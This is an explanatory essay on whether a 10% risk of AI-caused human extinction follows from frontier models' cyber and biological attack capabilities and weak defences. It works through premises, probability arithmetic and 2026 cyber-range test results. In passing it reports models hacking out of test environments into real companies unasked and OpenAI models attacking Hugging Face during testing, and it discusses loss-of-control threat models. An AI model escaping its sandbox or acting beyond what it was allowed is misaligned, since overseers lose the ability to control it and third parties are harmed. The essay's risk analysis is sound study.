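# Does a 10% or greater risk of human extinction from AI follow from what frontier models can attack and how weak biosecurity and cybersecurity are?

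## The 10% estimate and what it refers to

AI researchers have guessed for years at the chance that their technology ends humanity, but few people outside the field paid much attention until September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hours later, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% (TechSpot, 2026).

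Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are becoming strong at attacking computers and at biology, and the world defends itself poorly in both fields. Some people think these two facts alone are enough to expect a figure of this size. Hubinger argued from something else, so whether a 10% risk of human extinction follows from these facts is a separate question from whether Hubinger is right.

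### What Hubinger said

Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reproduces his two relevant posts. In the first, he wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and was not clearly on track to get one.

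In the second post he wrote that he thought "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* pointed out that the estimate is his own, not the company's. He gave no calculation for it in either post.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explained recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design and build its successor with no human help. If the successor is better at the job, it can build a better one again, and people may lose the ability to follow or check the process. AI was already doing some of this work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase. An April model, told to make a small training program run faster, achieved a speedup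 of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Claude was still well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue, and Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. In September, SiliconANGLE noted that no lab had announced a working version. So Hubinger's 10% estimate is mostly about systems that did not exist when he made it.

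His remark about present models is based on Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" in that report, up from "very low" in February. The same article treated another disclosure as more serious, that the filters meant to stop a model helping with biological weapons were off for contractors' chats for eleven months. That disclosure is relevant to the argument from attack capabilities and weak defences, not to self-improvement.

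### Why the number spread

Researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before. Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement of this kind since 2023. The largest was a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways of pacing development. This time, a senior employee who was staying in the job backed the warning and gave a number, one in ten, that anyone can compare with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane or a drug. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators to a briefing, and Representative Ted Lieu cited the exchange as a reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Bill, which he supports.

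Critics called it marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. That is a reasonable answer for Coxon, but it doesn't cover Hubinger, who stayed. Still, warning investors that a company's product could kill them is not obviously a good way to raise the share price.

### The argument from attack and defence

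The argument examined here is based on models' offensive capability and the state of the defences. Offensive capability is what a model can do, or help a person do, to damage computer systems or cause biological harm. The biological defences are called biosecurity, which covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) gives a popular version of the argument, in which AI speeds up the science, laboratory tools get cheaper, and health authorities recognise a new disease too late. The article compares this with cybersecurity, where defenders are also trying to build detection and prevention faster than new attacks appear. It also raises concerns about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them, because changes may remove the company's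 built-in safeguards.

That story needs only a person with bad intentions and a good enough model. The AI doesn't have to improve itself or have aims of its own. But the story ends in an outbreak much harder to contain than COVID, and a great deal more would have to happen before everyone died.

The two arguments start from different premises, so evidence can affect one without affecting the other. If recursive self-improvement stalled for twenty years, Hubinger's stated reason for 10% within a decade would no longer hold, but someone who fears engineered disease would have no particular reason to worry less. If governments fixed biosecurity and software companies patched their products much faster than they do now, the argument from weak defences would lose most of its force. Hubinger's would lose less, at least for anyone who thinks a superintelligence would find another way to cause extinction.

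Attack capability is also part of the loss-of-control story. Coxon's thread predicted systems that could "hack anything" and gain real power and resources. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, supported Coxon by pointing to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to. In both cases, hacking skill matters because it helps an AI system escape its overseers, and poor security makes that easier. The 10% estimate still depends on there being a system that would use that capability against everyone.

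The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger has always been the power that superintelligence will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than rogue AI. He thinks people who find rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk for that reason. His view is close to the attack argument, although he too is writing about superintelligence and not the models now on sale.

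Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes AI-caused disasters seriously, including biological ones and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also doubts Hubinger's mechanism. He thinks AI tools speed up research, but human bottlenecks remain and the models' abilities are very uneven, so he expects "lossy self-improvement" rather than an explosion. A reader commented on the piece that self-improvement may not be needed, because OpenAI's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing that summer, which seemed to the reader like a substantial loss of control at current ability. Whichever of them is right about that, Lambert accepts that the attacks are worth worrying about and that security is poor, and his estimate is still far below 10%. If he is wrong, his mistake must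 be about some further step between a bad attack and extinction.

### What people count as "doom"

Numbers like Hubinger's are usually called p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give it without a date or exact definition. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

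Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe are very different outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human being. A catastrophe is a disaster far short of that, and each study sets its own threshold. One threshold is more than 1 million deaths, or about one in 8,000 people now alive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Such a loss of control could leave billions of people alive but with no say in what happens to them.

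The posts from that one week in September describe different events that are easily confused. Hubinger gave a probability that all humans will die within a decade. Coxon gave no probability, but wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a shorter period. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Marks as writing of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if so. Semafor reported Christiano as one of several pioneers who backed the warning of potential extinction, although his statement is conditional and refers to most people, not all. Semafor's report is fair as a description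 of the mood, but a tally of expert opinion should not count these four posts as support for the same claim.

The older estimates that newspapers cite alongside Hubinger's have the same problem. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, while calling such figures gut feeling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher, but it is hard to say which outcomes would count.

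Misuse and loss of control are causes of harm. In misuse, people do harm using an AI model as a tool. In loss of control, an AI system does harm by pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. Either could in principle lead to a small disaster or a very large one, through a cyberattack or a disease. The phrase "loss of control" causes some confusion because it also appears in the definition of existential catastrophe, where the loss is permanent and concerns humanity's whole future. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company temporarily lost control of some software, but humanity did not lose control over its future.

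### How the event and the date change a "10%"

Hubinger's estimate is unusually specific for this subject, with a clear event (everyone dies) and a period of ten years. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts poll of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5% to AI advances causing extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but the question as Nolan reports it has no deadline and counts outcomes other than extinction. A person could consistently answer 10% to that question and well under 1% to Hubinger's.

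The survey's two answers also seem inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it should have the smaller probability, but the survey's estimate for it is twice as large. Wording alone seems able to change an answer of this kind by a factor of two.

A higher percentage can also be a much weaker claim. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to evaluate 24 risks from AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance, within five years, that AI either acquires dangerous weapons capabilities or does harm on a scale that could kill millions. The percentage is twice Hubinger's and the period is half as long, but a disaster that killed 5 million people would count and leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Under that wording, AI acquiring the capabilities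 might count even if nobody died.

Estimates over periods of different lengths can be compared using the annual hazard, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* stays the same every year, the chance of the event within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. A 10% chance over ten years corresponds to a hazard of about 1.05% a year. A 10% chance over a century corresponds to about 0.1% a year, or roughly 1% over the first decade. The one-in-five estimate over five years, which is for a much milder event, corresponds to about 4.4% a year, or 36% over ten years. A 10% estimate with no time period is compatible with nearly any hazard.

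A constant hazard is a simplifying assumption and does not describe Hubinger's view. He thinks the risk is low now and expects it to become serious if superintelligence arrives. The argument from attack capabilities and weak defences, however, rests on two facts about the present. If those facts alone were enough to give a 10% risk over a decade, a constant hazard would imply about a 1% chance of human extinction in the coming year, from models much like today's. Hubinger's posts suggest otherwise. A defender of the argument can reply that the hazard starts lower and rises as models improve faster than defences do. That seems reasonable to me, but the estimate then also depends on a forecast about future models and defences.

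## The argument, premise by premise

The short version of the argument from attack and defence has only two premises, that frontier models are capable and that defences are weak. Its conclusion is that there is at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. This version is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form, and the writers who come close to it draw a weaker conclusion.

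Noah Smith (2026), in *Here's how we're all going to die*, comes closest to this argument. He thinks AI could soon let a single angry person start a pandemic that ends civilisation. His offhand estimate is that AI-enabled bioterrorism has about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction. The first claim is weaker than his title suggests, because in the worst case he describes, about a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, survives the disease. He sets no deadline. He uses only the biological evidence because he thinks cyberattacks are trivial next to a pandemic.

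People who argue about AI risk usually leave some premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts but left out about a third of their causal claims. These figures depend on what the language models judged to be missing, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The short version of the extinction argument likewise gives two facts but omits the causal steps that would connect them to everyone's death.

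### The missing steps

With those steps put back, the argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models have, or will soon have, strong offensive capabilities.
2. Biosecurity and cybersecurity are too weak to stop their use.
3. Someone, or some AI system, will use them with the aim or effect of killing everyone.
4. Such an attack can reach every human being.

This is a generous statement of the argument. It includes capabilities that models will soon have, so poor test results for today's models don't refute it. It requires defences to fail only once. The attacker doesn't have to want extinction, since a weapon made for a smaller purpose could spread further than its maker intended. The first attack doesn't have to kill everyone either, because famine or a further attack could kill the survivors.

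The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises in the short version, that models can attack and that defences are weak, however much evidence there is for them. Both premises could be true even if nobody ever tried to kill everyone. They could also be true if somebody tried every year and each attack killed a million people before it died out. After a decade of such attacks, more than 99.8% of humanity would still be alive.

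*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues, about AI risk in general, that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. A financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself kill everyone, because people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The paper gives no probability of its own.

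Researchers have begun to fill in some of the steps, mostly the early ones. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that AI companies test whether their models can find and exploit software flaws, but that few published risk models explain how those skills would lead to harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to threatening humanity, and sketched some. Chin's pathway for biological and similar weapons runs from a capable model through a release to mass injury and death. Chin's definition of a catastrophe includes several million deaths, so even this pathway stops far short of extinction.

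An argument with only two premises can be sound if its conclusion is modest enough. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* starts from the claims that AI will probably change life on Earth extremely fast and that people find fast change hard to steer. It concludes only that the change could turn out very badly for humanity, and it states explicitly that this implies nothing about how likely extinction is. The short version could be repaired in the same way, by concluding only that AI-assisted attacks are a serious danger, but its premises don't establish a 10% risk of extinction.

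### Misuse and loss of control

The argument has two versions. In the misuse version, a person carries out the attack with a model that may work exactly as its developers designed it. In the loss-of-control version, an AI system carries out the attack, and it can exploit weak biosecurity and cybersecurity to do so. Either attacker could exploit the same unpatched computer network.

The AI has to do more in the loss-of-control version than in the misuse version. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence as the main things to assess in a system that might act independently. A model with very little autonomy could still assist a harmful user. The misuse version depends more on people, because someone must want a result that would also kill them, their family and everyone on their own side, or be reckless enough to risk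 it.

An objection to one version can therefore not apply to the other at all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls that his main argument in a January 2025 conversation was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. This challenges the loss-of-control version's assumption that an AI would make the attempt, but it doesn't apply to misuse, where a human supplies the motive. Gowers now puts his earlier arguments among those that come to mind first and already have well-known replies.

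One such reply, from Sienicki and Sienicki, is that a system doesn't need feelings or hostility to behave dangerously, because extra resources and continued operation could help it complete many different tasks. They add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power. The reply makes an attempt by an AI conceivable, but we would need much more evidence to give it a probability.

Better alignment also affects the two versions differently. A model that reliably does what its user asks is safer in the loss-of-control version, but it could be ideal for a malicious user unless it also refuses harmful requests. Smith's scenario involves such an obedient model. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue more broadly that not everything depends on alignment, and treat AI takeover and new destructive technologies as separate challenges.

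In the misuse version, it is hard to say how much of the danger to blame on AI. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. In the engineered-disease story, Benthall writes, the direct hazard is the disease, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. If such a disease is possible, somebody might still make it without AI, only later. He concludes that people who take the danger seriously should be urgently concerned with public health institutions and with liability rules that cover everyone, including those who use AI.

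Benthall is right that the misuse version of the argument depends on facts about biology that AI researchers can't settle. But timing could matter a great deal. If AI brings a weapon forward by twenty years, defenders lose twenty years of preparation, and if it removes the need for rare expertise, many more people can try to build one. A careful estimate of extinction risk "from AI" would count only the difference between the risk over the decade with AI and the risk without it.

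The risks from the two versions can be added together, so neither has to reach 10% on its own. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay addressed to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides an estimate of 12% into 6% from loss of control and 6% from other routes, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war made more likely by AI. However, the estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive.

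### Putting numbers on the premises

The chance that all four premises hold within a given period is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The vertical bar means "given that". The third factor, for example, is the chance that someone makes the attempt, given that strong offensive capabilities exist and the defences are too weak to stop them. The last factor has to be the chance that an attack does reach everyone, not just that it could. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, the multiplication rule doesn't require the events to be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier events into account.

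This example uses invented numbers and covers ten years. Suppose strong offensive capabilities are certain, so the first factor is 1. Suppose also that the chance that defences are too weak is 0.5, the chance that someone then tries to kill everyone is 0.4, and the chance that the attack reaches everyone is 0.5. The product is 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. The table shows how the product changes when only the last factor changes.

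| Chance that the attack reaches everyone | Extinction within ten years | Equivalent annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.05% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.51% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.20% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Two people could agree completely about the models, the defences and the attackers, and still have estimates of the probability of extinction that differ by a factor of fifty. In this example, both would put the probability of an attempt to kill everyone at 20%, and they would disagree only about how likely it is that anyone would survive it.

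The last column of the table assumes the same hazard every year. In the first row, a 10% risk over ten years corresponds to a hazard of slightly more than 1% a year, because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived until then. If frontier models were instead harmless for the first seven years and dangerous for the last three, the hazard in those three years would have to be about 3.5% a year to give the same 10%.

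*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls risk models "conjunctive" when a disaster needs several conditions at once. The disaster then can't be more probable than the least probable condition. Even if capabilities, weak defences and an attempt were all certain, a 10% risk of extinction would still require the attack to have at least a 10% chance of reaching everyone. Someone who puts that chance at 1% can't get to a 10% risk through better evidence that models are good at hacking.

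### How multiplying can mislead

Some people who worry about AI distrust multiplying the probabilities of stages, because it can make almost anything look unlikely. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from the 2016 Republican primaries. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which implies an overall chance of less than 2%. After Trump had got through four stages, the remaining two implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. According to the essay, the main mistake is failing to make each stage's probability conditional on success at the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected, so his chances at the remaining stages should rise.

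The same mistake is easy to make about AI attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attack is equally likely to be generally easy or generally hard. If it is easy, the last three premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is hard, they each have a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is the case will give each premise 50% on its own, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, because if attack is easy, all three premises are likely to be true together. The correct conditional probabilities are 50% for the first of the three, 82% for the second given the first, and about 89% for the third given the other two.

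The strength of the correlation depends partly on the attacker. A capable AI system that planned ahead would have a reason to wait until it expected to succeed, so the fact that it attacked would be evidence that the attack would succeed. A person acting out of rage may attack whatever the odds, so an attempt is weaker evidence of success in the misuse version.

Repeated attempts can raise the total as well. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of killing everyone, fifty attacks would have about a 39% chance. But the 1% might instead be the chance that an attack of this kind is capable of killing everyone at all. In that case, the total chance would be at most 1% however many attacks there were. Much of the uncertainty about whether an attack can reach every human seems to be of this second sort, because it concerns general facts about disease and human survival that are the same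 for every attacker. Repetition makes it much more likely that somebody attempts an attack and that some attack kills a great many people, but it raises the chance of extinction by less.

There may also be several routes to extinction. In a "disjunctive" model, any of several conditions is enough for disaster, so the total probability is at least as high as the probability of the most likely condition. Three independent routes with a 3.5% chance each would give a total of about 10%. A low estimate for engineered disease therefore does not rule out a high total, but the extra probability has to come from other routes, and someone defending the 10% should be able to name them.

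Listing routes to extinction can inflate the estimate, an error that *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to write down very small probabilities. If they list ten routes and give each 1% because it sounds cautious, they get almost 10% in total, even if the true figure for most of the routes is one in a million. Adding routes raises the estimate, just as adding stages to an argument lowers it, and the estimate shouldn't depend on the number of either.

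### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published by Nick Bostrom in 2019, is the closest earlier argument, and it predates serious concern about frontier models. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make civilisation extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

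That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out forbidden acts. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining a history in which nuclear bombs turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but among billions of people some would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. The danger comes from people who have both the motive and the means. If, hypothetically, one person in a million had the motive and ten million people had the means, about ten would have both, assuming motive and means were unrelated. If only a thousand people had the means, the expected number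 would be 0.001. A technology that spreads the means widely could therefore make an attempt almost certain even if no one became more malicious.

He also describes a trade-off between how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. A weapon that destroys one city threatens civilisation only if it is very easy to make, because many attacks would be needed. A biological weapon that could kill billions in a single release could be just as dangerous even if it were considerably harder to make.

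Bostrom describes a destructive capability, weak defences and a reason to expect that someone will try, which together make up most of the argument about AI attacks. But his hypothesis is about "devastation", which he defines as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. With about 8 billion people alive, a disaster that just met the first threshold would kill 1.2 billion and leave 6.8 billion. He set the threshold below extinction because he was asking what would justify drastic changes to policing and government, and a disaster far short of extinction would be enough.

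Bostrom also defines a stronger hypothesis for existential catastrophe, but the paper is mainly about the weaker one. He regards even the weaker hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The weaker hypothesis also has no date. Someone could accept it in full and believe that the black ball is two centuries away, or that it has nothing to do with AI.

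Before the paper's journal publication, the economist Robin Hanson objected to its argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018). He doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warns of the costs of relying too much on governance. His doubt applies directly to AI attacks, because new technology can also give defenders better detection, medicines and software. Bostrom says that only nine states have nuclear weapons and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one, which he attributes partly to treaties and partly to the luck that bombs are hard to make. This example doesn't settle the matter, because one lucky result doesn't show how many technologies that could destroy civilization remain to be discovered. Hanson's warning about governance also has some force, since the general remedy Bostrom considers includes real-time surveillance of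 everyone, and a government with that power could permanently take away people's control over their future.

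## Cyberattack: what models can do, how systems are defended, and how much harm could follow

Hanson's point that new technology also helps defenders is easiest to check in computer security, where governments and AI companies published many measurements in 2026. Most cyberattacks depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in how someone set it up. An attacker has to find the vulnerability and then develop an exploit, a working way to use it. A defender who finds the same flaw can write a patch that removes it, but the patch protects only the people who install it.

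### What frontier models can do

The newest public measurement comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to take over with no human help. The institute designed its recent ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the older ranges, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Of the OpenAI models tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

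GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

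The conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public version, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Thesis9 concludes that a customer couldn't necessarily use the public version to break into a real company. The result is better evidence of what the model could do for someone who had it without safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC still took the result seriously and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

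Eight months earlier, models were only beginning to solve much easier ranges. The institute estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network, would take a person 20 hours. The Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The table gives the results on all three ranges, newest first.

| Published | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
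|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
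| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | none |

The AI Security Institute explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers the April results, why the older ranges were easier than real networks. The model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. Zero Energy's stronger controls address part of this objection, but the institute has yet to publish a result against a team that is trying to remove the model from the network.

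The model's failure on Cooling Tower in April also gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part.

The AI Security Institute also gives models shorter tasks that each test a single skill. In late 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the success rate on these tasks at 50%. It also recorded the first model to complete an expert-level task, meaning one that usually needs more than ten years of experience. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks.

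### How fast the models are improving

The institute measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raises the growth that the estimate implies over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

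Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. The suite contains six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. At the February rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months after releasing Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because six tasks are very few and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend or are a one-time jump above the old one.

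The estimates have errors in both directions. The institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can read and write on each task, which makes models comparable across years but understates what the best ones can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The trend doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering in a similar way, gets 4.2 months.

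Some of the tests that developers run are harder. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, gives a model credit only for completing a whole operation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the scores that developers had published by June. The highest was 36.7%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's safety report gave a score of 0% for Muse Spark, and Google reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

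Those scores predate the Astra models. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The premise that frontier models have strong offensive cyber capabilities is therefore well supported. The public tests leave it uncertain how often the models would succeed against a large organisation with a competent security team on duty.

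### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had made a similar decision in April. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because it considered the model too powerful (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally powerful model. The project included up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview.

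Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits for flaws it already knows about. Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and caused no disaster when it launched. Epoch thinks they were misled partly because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on the older benchmarks.

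It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, very widely used and heavily checked software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code.

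Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch concludes that the abilities are real, and that if they became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid many more successful attacks.

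Limiting a model's release can only delay wider access to similar capabilities, perhaps not for long. The AI Security Institute found that a leading open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most software flaws affect one product, and its maker can repair them. A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to fix, because every product that uses the method must replace it. The main concern here is public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret and check each other's identity. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly.

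On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Post-quantum methods are newer, use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

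Outsiders therefore can't check how serious the weaknesses are, but a second government has confirmed that they exist. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. His agency had learned of it from the US through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

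Others sounded more urgent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince called it "a big deal" and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common kinds of public-key encryption. His advice is about what to replace and doesn't show that anyone can break either kind in practice.

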